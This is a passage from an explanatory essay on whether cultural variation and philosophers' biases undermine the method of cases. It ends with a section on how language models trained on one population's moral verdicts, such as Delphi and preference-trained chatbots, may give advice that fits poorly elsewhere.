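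Answers can still be useful evidence when the ceiling on their accuracy is low. In her 2012 reply, Nagel uses a minimal standard, on which intuitions count as evidence if they are more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose each person independently has a 56 per cent chance of giving the right answer, and out of 100 people, 56 choose A and 44 choose B. This result is about 18 times as probable if A is right as it is if B is right (the ratio is (0.56/0.44)¹², where the exponent is the number of people who chose A minus the number who chose B). The hundred opinions together would therefore be fairly strong evidence, even though each one alone would be very weak evidence.

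Adding 100 people from another culture, 45 of whom choose A, brings the totals to 101 for A and 99 for B and lowers the ratio to (0.56/0.44)², or about 1.6. The 11-point gap between the cultures removes nearly all of the evidence in this example, even though it hardly helps to predict which two people will disagree. Both calculations assume that people make mistakes independently, which is false if many of them misread the story in the same way. They also assume that people are right more often than not, which restrictionists doubt.

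### Different meanings and different moral truths

The ceiling applies only if everyone is answering the same question. Stich discusses Sosa's suggestion that groups may mean different things by a word such as "know". He also discusses Frank Jackson's stronger claim that if two people disagree about a standard Gettier case and neither is confused about the details, they have different concepts of knowledge. Both could then be right, just as an English person and an American can both be right about which floor is the first.

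It is hard to tell when a difference in answers is a difference in meaning. Stich points out that neither philosophers nor linguists agree on a test. Jackson finds different concepts wherever people persistently disagree about Gettier cases, while the philosopher Jerry Fodor would hardly ever find them. Without a test, anyone can dismiss any awkward result as a difference in meaning. The reply also doesn't explain disagreement within groups well, since two native English speakers in the same lecture hall are unlikely to have different concepts of knowledge whenever they disagree about Bob.

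Moral disagreements are harder to explain away as differences in word meaning. If one clan thinks a man who killed by accident should die and another thinks he should go free, they disagree about what to do with him, whatever their words for "wrong" mean.

A moral relativist can reply instead that group membership does bear on the truth. On a simple version of relativism, an act is wrong in a society if the society's moral standards forbid it. A relativist can say that a Suku man who killed by accident really did owe two slaves, as Suku custom demanded, and that someone who kills by accident in Los Angeles has no such debt.

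Relativism protects both verdicts, but it makes them much less useful. Utilitarianism is a claim about what everyone ought to do. If moral truth varies between societies, the verdict that the surgeon may not kill her healthy patient shows only that utilitarianism is false in societies with standards like ours. The relativist therefore accepts a large restriction on what intuitions can prove.

It is also unclear which group would set the standard. Judgements about sacrificing one person to save several vary with country, class, gender and generation, and everyone belongs to several of these groups at once. Even within a single group, people are often almost evenly divided. A relativist could appeal to a society's laws and customs instead of majority opinion, but surveys about trolley cases do not measure laws or customs. Relativism is also much less attractive outside ethics, because whether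 Paul knows that his wife is in hospital can hardly depend on the reader's nationality.

### Whether anything shows which group is right

Nagel thinks we have independent grounds for trusting judgements about knowledge. People attribute knowledge constantly. "Know" is the eighth most common verb in English, and Nagel reports that all the languages in a large international database of vocabularies have a verb for knowing. We also use these judgements to predict what others will do. Someone who wrongly assumes that a colleague knows about a cancelled meeting will see him turn up for it, and can learn from the mistake. If our verdicts on Gettier cases come from the same ability, they share its good record.

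Stich replied that attributing beliefs and knowledge is universal only in the sense that speaking a language is, which leaves plenty of room for differences. He cited a study of children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand. In all five countries, children between the ages of three and five came to understand that other people can have false beliefs. But the researchers regarded this as a common starting point from which adults in different cultures develop quite different ideas about the mind.

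Nagel answered that cultures need not judge cases the same way, so long as people in each are right more often than wrong. She also noted that philosophers in India and Tibet were discussing cases roughly like Gettier's as early as the eighth century and agreed that the person in them lacks knowledge, a verdict they can't have learned from modern Western philosophy.

Her argument is convincing for everyday judgements about who knows what. It is weaker for Gettier cases, because people who got only those wrong would rarely notice. If asked, Bob will say that Jill drives an American car, whether or not his belief counts as knowledge. The argument supports intuitions about names and moral judgements even less. Someone who is wrong about whether it is permissible to push a man off a bridge will not find out through a failed prediction. And if two groups did disagree about a Gettier case, knowing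 that both are generally reliable would not show which one was right.

Egler looks for evidence that could settle particular disputes. He imagines a laboratory with 100 microscopes of one type and 100 of another. The first type shows a molecule as round and the second shows it as oval, so at most half are right. Then the supplier reports that the second type has a faulty lens that distorts round objects. The laboratory now has no reason to distrust the first type, although half of its microscopes still give the wrong answer. Likewise, Egler argues, psychologists may discover that one group's verdict comes from an error, and the other group can then keep its own verdict.

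One of his two examples is the finding by Yu Izumi and colleagues that the answer options for the Gödel story are ambiguous in Japanese. If East Asian participants misunderstood the options, their answers are no reason to doubt Western participants' answers. But the Hong Kong students in the 2004 study read the story in English, so a faulty translation cannot explain the original difference.

Egler's other example is free will. Some people give compatibilist answers because they add indeterminism to the story, so he concludes that incompatibilists could keep their verdict even if another culture disagreed. However, as he mentions in a footnote, Murray and Nahmias trace many incompatibilist answers to a different mistake, and researchers still dispute which side is more confused. The intuitions on both sides may therefore be unreliable.

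Egler also denies that a difference between groups must mean that someone is irrational. Suppose people in a dangerous place, where mistakes have serious consequences, demand very strong evidence before they call anything knowledge, while people in a safer place demand less. Stefano takes a tin of chickpeas from the cupboard, wonders whether foreign spies have replaced the contents with stones, and decides that he knows there are chickpeas inside. The cautious community might deny that he knows and the other might agree with him, and each standard would suit the conditions in which people use it.

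This seems right, but a rational verdict can still be false. Palaeontologists who weigh the same evidence differently may reasonably disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, but at least one of their conflicting views is wrong. A philosopher who wants to use a verdict as evidence needs it to be true. Egler accepts that variation can raise doubts when nobody knows the source of the conflicting verdicts. His examples therefore provide the "further support" that the restrictionist asks for, rather than showing that philosophers can do without it.

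### Whether the argument leads to general scepticism

Timothy Williamson has objected that we judge imaginary cases with the same ability we use to judge real ones, not with a special faculty. We decide whether Paul knows where his wife is in the same way we decide whether a neighbour knows that his car has a flat tyre. If variation discredits our judgements about Paul, it seems to discredit our judgements about the neighbour too, and restrictionists do not want to give up ordinary knowledge.

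Weinberg replied in 2007 that we should distrust a source of evidence when we have no good way to detect and correct its errors, not merely because it sometimes errs. He called sources that we can correct "hopeful". Vision is hopeful because we can check what we see by other means. Koriat's participants misjudged the lines, but any of them could have checked with a ruler. Philosophers have no comparable way to check intuitions about reference or knowledge.

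Other philosophers think that this standard is too strict. Someone who remembers what she was daydreaming about on the bus usually can't check the memory, but she has no reason to disregard it. Nagel also points out that Weinberg exempts our ability to read other people's minds from his criticism, because we use it to make predictions and can learn when they fail. She argues that if verdicts on Gettier cases come from that ability, they should be exempt as well. Brown (2013), in *Intuitions, evidence and hopefulness*, raises further objections to Weinberg's account and concludes that experimental philosophers have not shown that their results threaten philosophical intuition in particular.

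Machery's later Unreliability argument deals with part of the problem. Nearly everyone who looks at a table agrees that it is a table, so close to 100 per cent of them could be right. A standard that rejects evenly split verdicts therefore does not rule out ordinary perception.

His Dogmatism argument is harder to limit to philosophy. Scientists, judges and historians often disagree with equally well-placed people, and it would be drastic for all of them to suspend judgement. Philosophers also disagree about whether peers who disagree should suspend judgement. If peers should, it seems that philosophers ought to suspend judgement about that principle too, and then they cannot use it to argue for restrictionism.

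The Unreliability argument may have a similar weakness. Dixon (2024), in *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, argues that once its premises are stated precisely, they either defeat themselves or lack justification. This could happen because philosophers usually defend a principle about when to trust evidence by giving examples, such as the woman whose whole culture agrees with her or the laboratory with two types of microscope, and relying on the reader's verdict. A restrictionist can answer that some verdicts are known exceptions because nearly everyone shares them. That may be true of these examples, but it is the kind of empirical assumption that Weinberg and colleagues told philosophers not to make.

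### From tested cases to untested ones

Machery's conclusion covers most of the cases philosophers use, although researchers have surveyed only a small fraction of them. Symons (2019), in *Experimental Philosophy Within its Proper Bounds*, thinks Machery overstates what the results mean for philosophical method, but agrees that philosophers should keep many of the insights and good habits that came from the surveys.

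Machery does give a reason to expect unreliable judgements about other cases. As LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) explains, philosophers use cases to choose between theories that agree about everyday situations, so they have to invent strange situations that separate features which normally go together. For example, the person we credit with a theorem is usually the person who proved it, but in Kripke's story about Gödel they are different people. Machery thinks this strangeness makes the judgements unreliable.

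The surveys support him only partly. People were almost evenly divided about the story of Bill, who lives in a deterministic universe. But a large majority gave the same answer to the story about Martin's chip, which is at least as strange as the one about a stolen proof.

The choice of cases also matters, and researchers tend to test famous ones. A case may have become famous because almost everyone who heard it gave the same verdict, which would make the tested cases look more reliable than the rest. Researchers may also have looked for cases where they expected a difference, which would make the tested cases look less reliable. A fairer test would take cases at random from philosophy books and journals, much as Cova and colleagues sampled experiments, and try them on several populations. The sample would have to be large. If 30 cases out of 50 produced serious disagreement, the 95 per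 cent interval for the share of all such cases would run from about 46 to 72 per cent, so it would still be uncertain whether Machery was right about most of them.

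## Whether philosophers' judgements are better than other people's

Nearly all the surveys that restrictionists rely on were of students, internet users or passers-by. Philosophers who use the method of cases can reply that they are experts, and that surveys of untrained people are poor evidence of how reliable experts are, just as first-year students' readings of X-rays would be poor evidence of how accurate radiologists are. This reply is called the expertise defence.

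### Judging differently and judging better

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions both differ from other people's and are less open to influences unrelated to the truth, such as the order in which stories are presented. A difference alone is not enough, because philosophers might differ by being more biased.

Timothy Williamson argued in 2011 that the burden of proof lies with the critics. He reasoned that we usually assume years of training in a discipline make people better at its characteristic tasks, and that philosophy is a fairly normal academic discipline, so anyone who thinks it is an exception should provide evidence. Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues had put the burden on the other side in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (2010), because the defence depends on the empirical claim that philosophical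 training protects people well enough from the mistakes found in surveys. Nado notes in *Philosophical expertise* that much of the debate has been about who has to prove what.

Research on other kinds of expertise gives some reason to doubt the comparison with radiologists. Bach (2019) explains in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status* that experts do better than novices in fields such as weather forecasting and chess, but generally not in clinical psychiatry or long-term political forecasting. The usual explanation is feedback. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether she was right, but philosophers have no such check on their verdicts. Several philosophers have used this research to cast doubt on philosophical expertise, though Bach thinks the research does not undermine it.

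Philosophers get feedback from colleagues, who point out missed details and contradictions between their verdicts. This should help with careless reading and inconsistency, but it won't correct a mistake that they all share.

### The order and wording of moral cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The cases included trolley problems and pairs such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer him your own. The order changed the philosophers' answers about as much as it changed the other two groups'.

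Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch version of the trolley problem and one other, in which the bystander either pushes a man into the trolley's path or drops him through a trapdoor, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

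Across all participants, the average rating for turning the trolley was 3.2 when that story came first and 4.2 when it came second. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the order moved the average from slightly good to slightly bad. The average for pushing the man changed less, from 5.5 when that story came first to 5.2 when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the order affected philosophers' ratings less than other people's, or that the instruction to reflect reduced the effect of order.

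The researchers also checked how often people gave both stories the same rating, which suggests that those people saw no moral difference. Equal ratings were more common when the switch story came second. Based on the published odds ratios, this order roughly doubled the odds of equal ratings among philosophers and tripled them among other academics. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the study doesn't show that philosophers resist this effect better, but it doesn't rule out a moderate advantage.

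Specialists in ethics did no better than other philosophers. Only 26 per cent of them gave equal ratings when the switch came first, compared with 56 per cent when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. There were only 99 specialists, and the difference between them and their colleagues was not significant. But even without the order effect, their disagreement would be a problem for the expertise defence. When the switch came second, 56 per cent of the ethicists treated the cases alike and 44 per cent did not, so on the face of it at least 44 per cent were wrong. (A seven-point scale is coarse, however, and someone who thinks pushing is slightly worse might still give both acts the same number.)

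Participants then read about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other would have a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read a version that gave the number of deaths instead, or a similar story about a nuclear accident. In the first such story they read, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the risky programme when the wording was about saving people, and 79 per cent when it was about deaths. Because Schwitzgebel and Cushman assigned the wording at random, presumably at least about 47 per cent of these philosophers would have responded differently to the other version. For the other academics, the minimum is 40 per cent.

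The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the two wordings differ in meaning, because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that specialists would probably know the numbers are meant to be exact, yet philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects did not seem less affected by the wording.

The evidence that order affects philosophers' principles is weaker. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw the switch case before the footbridge case endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw the cases in the opposite order. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a small difference in the other direction. Philosophers' principles may be steadier than their reactions to cases, though the later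 study also changed the materials.

### "You" and "Jim"

Tobia and colleagues tested another influence that should be irrelevant, whether the person in the story is the reader or someone else. They used a story by Bernard Williams in which a traveller comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain says that if the traveller kills one captive himself, the other nineteen will go free. The traveller is "you" in one version and Jim in the other. Participants said whether the traveller was morally obliged to shoot.

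They also gave philosophers two versions of the switch case and compared the answers with those that Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz had collected from undergraduates. The table includes the disease and nuclear stories for comparison.

| Judgement | Versions compared | Philosophers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the risky programme | "Die", "saved" | 79%, 32% | 83%, 43% |
| Obliged to shoot one captive | "You", "Jim" | 36%, 9% | 19%, 53% |
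| Permissible to throw the switch | "You", "John" | 89%, 64% | 65%, 90% |

Undergraduates were more willing to approve of the killing when someone else did it, whereas philosophers were more willing to approve when they imagined doing it themselves. This difference does not help the expertise defence. A philosopher might answer that she can trust her own motives more than Jim's. Tobia and colleagues reply that she would need evidence that philosophers believe this about themselves and that the belief is true.

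These were small studies, with 62 philosophers for the first story and 49 for the second. The percentages for the switch match 24 of 27 and 14 of 22 philosophers, which gives a p-value of about 0.046, just below the 0.05 threshold. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that a later study by Tobia, Gretchen Chapman and Stich replicated the effect.

### Testing specialists

Tobia and colleagues accept that their results don't count against the view that only ethicists are experts about ethics. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* makes the same objection to a study in which philosophers were no less prone than lay people to a bias in interpreting words. On this view, philosophers are lay people on subjects outside their specialty.

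In 2016, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann compared judgements about knowledge and found that epistemologists, who specialise in the theory of knowledge, did better than lay people in some respects. But most epistemologists also attributed knowledge in cases modelled on a famous story in which a man looks at the only real barn in an area full of convincing fakes and correctly believes that it is a barn. The standard view in the literature is that he doesn't know this, so the intuition that philosophers call accepted may not be the one that most experts have.

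A 2022 study tested expert ethicists and lay people for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases too, but had a slight advantage over lay people in some cases. This is a little more encouraging for the expertise defence than the earlier results, though the advantage is much smaller than the one radiologists have over students. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, the researchers' Daily Nous piece, suggests that the defence might protect philosophers who don't do experiments only temporarily, since it is relatively easy to test experts for the same influences. Schulz and colleagues found that knowing more about the free will debate did not remove the link between personality and people's answers, although few of their participants were experts.

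### Philosophers as outliers

The best evidence that philosophers differ from other people comes from judgements about knowledge. *Expert or Esoteric?* (Starmans and Friedman, 2020) compared 204 philosophers with 1,581 academics from seven other disciplines and 336 lay people. The other academics are a useful comparison group because they are also highly educated and pursue knowledge for a living.

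In some Gettier cases, the other academics and the lay people attributed knowledge but the philosophers did not. Reminding participants that the character could be mistaken made the other academics and the lay people much less willing to attribute knowledge, but had no effect on the philosophers. The philosophers may have thought more carefully about the possibility of error, or simply have seen the sceptical argument before and had an answer ready.

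Starmans and Friedman conclude that philosophers have a substantially different concept of knowledge from everyone else. In *Not Esoteric, Just Fallible*, Tsung-Hsing Ho replies that their results also contain evidence of philosophers' expertise. When a character's belief was false, no philosophers said she knew, but 29 per cent of the other academics and 52 per cent of the lay people did. Nearly everyone who studies knowledge agrees that a false belief cannot be knowledge. Even when the belief was true and justified in the ordinary way, the other academics attributed knowledge only 39 per cent of the time, so they hardly distinguished clear knowledge from clear error.

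Starmans and Friedman think that people who call a false belief knowledge don't mean it literally, and would rather say that the character "only thinks she knows" if they had the option. Ho replies that people may be just as careless about Gettier cases. This is a fair point, because when Machery and colleagues offered people a similar option, large majorities nearly everywhere denied that Paul knew his wife was in hospital.

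Whether philosophers are outliers also depends on the story. Starmans and Friedman find that lay people attribute knowledge when a character's evidence is authentic but not when it is only apparent. Peter's evidence was authentic because he really did put his own watch on the table before the burglar swapped it. His evidence would have been only apparent if he had seen a convincing fake with a real watch hidden underneath. Nagel, Mar and San Juan (2013), in *Authentic Gettier Cases*, disputed an earlier version of this claim. Ho accepts the claim and thinks that lay people may be right about authentic evidence, as a growing number of philosophers hold.

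### Training or selection

If philosophers agree with one another more than other people do about some Gettier cases, it may be because training taught them to notice that the character is right only by luck. Training may also have taught them which answer their teachers expect, or students who kept giving the other answer may have left philosophy.

Selection can make philosophers nearly unanimous even if nobody changes their mind. If 60 per cent of beginners deny knowledge, and those who attribute it are half as likely as the rest to continue at each of three stages, 92 per cent of the people who remain will deny knowledge (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4/8)). This resembles the process that Buckwalter and Stich proposed to explain why women leave philosophy, but it could happen even if men and women gave each verdict equally often.

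Comparing philosophers with other people at a single time can't separate these explanations. Student samples create other problems. A commenter on the Daily Nous post *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* objected that a study had compared two groups of students that had both taken some philosophy, so neither group represented experts or lay people. A better design would test students before their first course and test all of them again several years later, including those who had dropped out. If the students who stayed had agreed with their teachers from the beginning, selection would be the more likely explanation.

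Ho proposes training academics from other disciplines in philosophy and seeing whether they come to agree with philosophers. He thinks academics are so used to criticism that they are unlikely to accept an answer merely because a teacher favours it. That seems optimistic, since newcomers to any subject have some reason to defer to its experts. The test would be more convincing if the teachers presented arguments on both sides without revealing the standard answer.

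### A difficulty for both sides

These results make it harder for restrictionists to argue from surveys of lay people. If philosophers answer Gettier cases differently from everyone else, disagreement or cultural variation among lay people does not show that philosophers' answers are unreliable. Restrictionists then have to test philosophers directly, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did for trolley cases, though findings about trolley cases may not extend to judgements about knowledge.

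Defenders of the method of cases can't cite agreement among lay people in 24 places as support for the philosophers' verdict if they also say that lay people's verdicts don't matter. They would have to rely on agreement among philosophers instead. That agreement is weak evidence if training or selection would have produced it whether or not the verdict was true, for example because the philosophers learned the same answer from the same textbook.

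They can avoid this by showing that outsiders agree once they see what philosophers see. Ho cites experiments by Turri in which lay people usually denied knowledge in Gettier cases when the questions drew their attention to the structure of the case. This is some evidence that philosophers have noticed something real, though questions that direct attention to one feature of a story may also hint at the answer the researcher expects.

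## Training AI systems on one population's moral verdicts

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn moral verdicts from people, and companies offer the same model to users all over the world. If the people who supplied the verdicts all come from one population, users elsewhere may get moral advice that most of their neighbours would reject.

### How people's verdicts reach a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. This text includes advice columns, sermons, forum arguments and philosophy papers on the trolley problem, so the model learns which verdicts tend to follow which descriptions. People who write a lot online have the most influence at this stage, and there is usually no record of who they were.

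Next, raters choose the answer they prefer from several answers to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. These choices can express moral judgements even if nobody asks the raters for any. If a user asks whether to leave home against her parents' wishes, one rater may prefer an answer that stresses duty and another an answer that stresses independence.

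Developers also write down principles for their models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec, first published in 2024, as a shared framework for training, evaluating and governing the company's models, and as something outsiders can criticise. A developer that writes such principles decides which verdicts to favour, though it can ask the public for advice.

The raters are the best documented of these sources, at least for datasets anyone can download. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three such datasets, including its own, Community Alignment.

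| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Raters per prompt | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH (Anthropic, 2022) | 169,352 | 115 | 1 | 0% |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 | 1% |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 | 3,603 | At least 10 for 2,582 of the prompts | 66% |

Each HH rater made nearly 1,500 comparisons on average, so one person's moral outlook could affect a noticeable part of the data. Because only one rater judged each prompt, there is also no way to tell whether other people would have chosen differently. Companies may use different, private data for the models they sell now.

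### Delphi

Most language models learn moral verdicts along with everything else in their training data. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a system trained directly on such verdicts. Given a short description of an act, Delphi produces a judgement such as "it's rude". It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

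Delphi's training data, the Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, compiled from four existing datasets. The researchers generated many of these judgements by rule instead of collecting each one from a person. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a statement that this is rude, for Delphi to reject. They had no direct access to the people who gave the original judgements, but report that these were mainly educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

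Jiang and colleagues base their approach on Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements about cases and look for the patterns behind them. In support, they cite Knobe's finding that intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. They cite Stich and Machery only as critics who doubt the competence of the people surveyed. Stich and Machery's main objection, that answers differ between groups, is more relevant here. American crowdworkers may be a reasonable stand-in for other people if Knobe is right, but if answers vary as Stich and Machery argue, Delphi has learned one group's morality.

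Delphi's answers matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time on situations it had not seen in training. Three people judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. Majority voting makes agreement look higher than it is. If any one person had an 84 per cent chance of finding each answer plausible, at least two out of three would find it plausible about 93 per cent of the time. In a different test, with five people per situation, the researchers reported results separately for situations on which all five agreed and those on which they did not, which is more informative.

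Delphi's answers about other cultures were only sometimes accurate. It classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also classified eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Adding more crowdworkers from the same population would do little to correct this mistake, because few of them would know the custom.

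Delphi's training data also mix moral judgements with other kinds, as *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out in a reply to the first version of the Delphi paper. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which sounds like medical advice, and its verdict on a Mormon drinking coffee was "you shouldn't", which reflects a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues reply in the 2025 paper that there may be no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions, so they included both. But people disagree about whether an act is a moral matter, as Haidt and colleagues found with the story about the flag.

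### What a majority label leaves out

Suppose 56% of raters answer yes to a question and 44% answer no, the same 56 to 44 split that the Gödel story produces among Western participants. If the developer records only the majority answer, a model that learns this label perfectly will answer yes every time, just as it would if all the raters had said yes.

The developer then adds raters from a second population, 45 per cent of whom say yes. If the two groups are the same size, 50.5 per cent of all raters say yes and the label stays the same. If the second group makes up 60 per cent of the raters, the share falls to 49.4 per cent and the label changes to no. The model now gives the opposite answer, although the chance that two randomly chosen raters disagree has risen only from 49.3 per cent to 50.0 per cent.

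How much the second population loses from a model trained on the first population's majority label depends on how the two groups differ.

| Share answering yes in each population | People in the second population who agree with the first population's label | Who would agree with their own majority's label |
|---|---|---|
| 56% and 45% (what a name refers to) | 45% | 55% |
| 80% and 20% (an invented reversal) | 20% | 80% |
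| 90% and 70% (shared agreement) | 70% | 70% |

The last row matches the range of answers to the contrast question about the hospital story at nearly every site. One population's label would fit all of those sites about as well as their own. In the invented reversal, the label would be wrong for four fifths of the second population. For names, using the wrong population's label raises disagreement with the model by 10 percentage points, but 45 per cent of people disagree even when the label is right.

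Developers can preserve disagreement by training a model on the distribution of answers. Suppose 56% of people answer yes and 44% answer no, and let *q* be the probability that the model gives to yes. Developers commonly train such a model to minimise −[0.56 log *q* + 0.44 log(1 − *q*)], which penalises it for giving a low probability to answers that people gave. The minimum is at *q* = 0.56. If the developers replace everyone's answer with the majority label, the formula becomes −log *q*, and the minimum is at *q* = 1.

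This works less well for a chatbot that learns from comparisons, because training can remove most of the disagreement among raters even when it has been recorded correctly. In a standard method, a separate program scores the answers so that the difference *r* between two scores reflects how often raters prefer one to the other. If 56 per cent prefer answer A, *r* is log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty of strength *β* for departing from its earlier behaviour. The best solution multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving A by e^(*r*/*β*). If it originally gave A half the time and *β* is 0.1, a value developers often use, it will give A about 92 per cent of the time after training.

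A pooled distribution can hide a real reversal between populations. If one population splits 80 to 20 and another splits 20 to 80, pooling equal numbers of people from each gives an even split, which describes neither. To avoid this, the developer would have to record which population gave which answers and find a way to decide which population's answer each user should get. For names, this tailoring would help little, and it would give many users an answer based on their nationality that they personally reject.

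### Whose judgements models match

In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues published *Which Humans?*, a paper on which populations language models most resemble psychologically. Developers have since replaced the models of that time, but researchers are still asking the same question about newer ones.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, gave 19 models self-driving car dilemmas based on the Moral Machine. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English and used Google Translate to put them into 106 other languages. For each model, they measured how often it spared people over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit and people of high status over people of low status. They then calculated the distance between these six proportions and the human ones,

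√[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₆ − *h*₆)²]

where *m* is the model's proportion and *h* the human one. The distance can be anything from 0 to √6, or about 2.45.

Only three models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3, scored below 0.6, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 24 percentage points on each preference. GPT-4o Mini was furthest from people, mainly because its choices were nearly all-or-nothing. For example, it always spared people over pets, whereas human visitors did so most of the time. This looks like the effect of majority labels, but the test may be partly responsible. Jin and colleagues set the models to always give their most probable answer. A model that leaned 60 to 40 towards one option would therefore choose it every time it saw the same dilemma, making its answers look more one-sided than its underlying probabilities.

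The models did not generally match people better in widely spoken languages. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to human answers overall, with a distance of 0.38 in Chinese and 0.58 in English. A small distance is only as meaningful as the human data, and the Moral Machine's visitors were unrepresentative and had no option to treat people equally. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

Zhang and colleagues tested 21 newer models on everyday requests, such as travel advice and help with writing. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each request, people chose among four responses. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced and the last was the ordinary response of a Llama model. The values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel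 use to compare societies. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which emphasize physical and economic security, to self-expression values.

People in every country were spread across both dimensions. The models' English responses were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and only 41 per cent of people had scores at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model responses. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional responses in Hindi. However, the main analysis leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama response, which people happy with current models might pick. The study also measures what people want from a chatbot, which may differ from their moral views.

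A more recent test of 12 models also places them towards the Western, self-expressive end of the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. But *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that measurement noise was larger than the differences between models for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42 per cent). So the general direction is fairly well supported, but a claim that one company's model is more Western than another's could easily be wrong.

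*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models with people on real dilemmas rather than survey questions. The models' judgements matched people's when people mostly agreed. When people were divided, the models tended to follow the majority view, and they appealed to a narrower set of values than people did. If the models had simply learned a foreign population's morality, one would expect them to also do badly on some of the dilemmas that people agreed about.

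### Whether questionnaires predict what models do

Many of these studies give a model a questionnaire written for humans. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) tests three assumptions behind this practice: that a model's cultural leanings stay the same when the questionnaire's format changes, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model answer as a member of a particular culture would. The results show significant problems with relying on these questionnaires.

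Questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to what a model will recommend or choose. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) found that the values models express when questioned correlate only weakly with the actions they favour in realistic scenarios. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), a 2025 comparison by Gu and colleagues found that models' stated preferences differ substantially from those their choices reveal. People show a similar gap. In the experiments by Gold and colleagues, more participants said they would click the switch than did so when the meals were real.

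*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten models from different companies and parts of the world made almost identical choices in everyday scenarios, with correlations close to 1 between their patterns of values. Switching to a model from another country may therefore do little to change the values behind the advice. The study also found that models did up to 6.6 per cent worse when told to act as someone who holds a particular value than when asked which action best reflects that value. This small drop suggests that a model can recognise a group's values more reliably than it can play a member of the group.

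Tests of the newest models aim to address some of these problems. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares 40 questionnaire answers from each of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with 1,440 responses to situations in which values conflict. It subtracts each model's average score from its individual scores, so that a model that tends to agree does not appear to hold every value more strongly. Researchers who compare countries face the same problem with people who agree with everything.

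However, that study's scores come from GPT-4o, an older language model. Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, and it classified 80 to 91 per cent of their labelled responses correctly, depending on the language and the dimension. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of how models answer personal dilemmas, used no human raters. If the judge has learned one population's idea of what counts as a traditional or a selfish answer, its scores and any comparison based on them will reflect that idea.

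### Collecting more varied answers

PRISM was an early attempt to widen the pool of raters. It recruited 1,500 people, with balanced subsets for the United States and Britain, and showed them responses from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues argue that recruiting varied people is not enough if the responses are all alike, because raters can only choose from what they see. Across the models they tested, only 15 per cent of four-response sets included a traditional response.

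The proposed solution is to ask one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" at once, instead of generating each one separately. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30 to 53 per cent.

To test whether more varied responses improve training, the researchers had GPT-4o choose between responses to PRISM prompts as if it were a rater with a particular value, such as tradition. They then trained Llama models on those choices. With the original PRISM responses, the retrained models expressed the value better than the untrained ones only about half the time, no better than chance. With the more varied responses, they did so about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that training can pass on a preference when the options differ. It does not show that real traditional users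 would prefer the retrained models, because the same GPT-4o judge made the choices and assessed the results.

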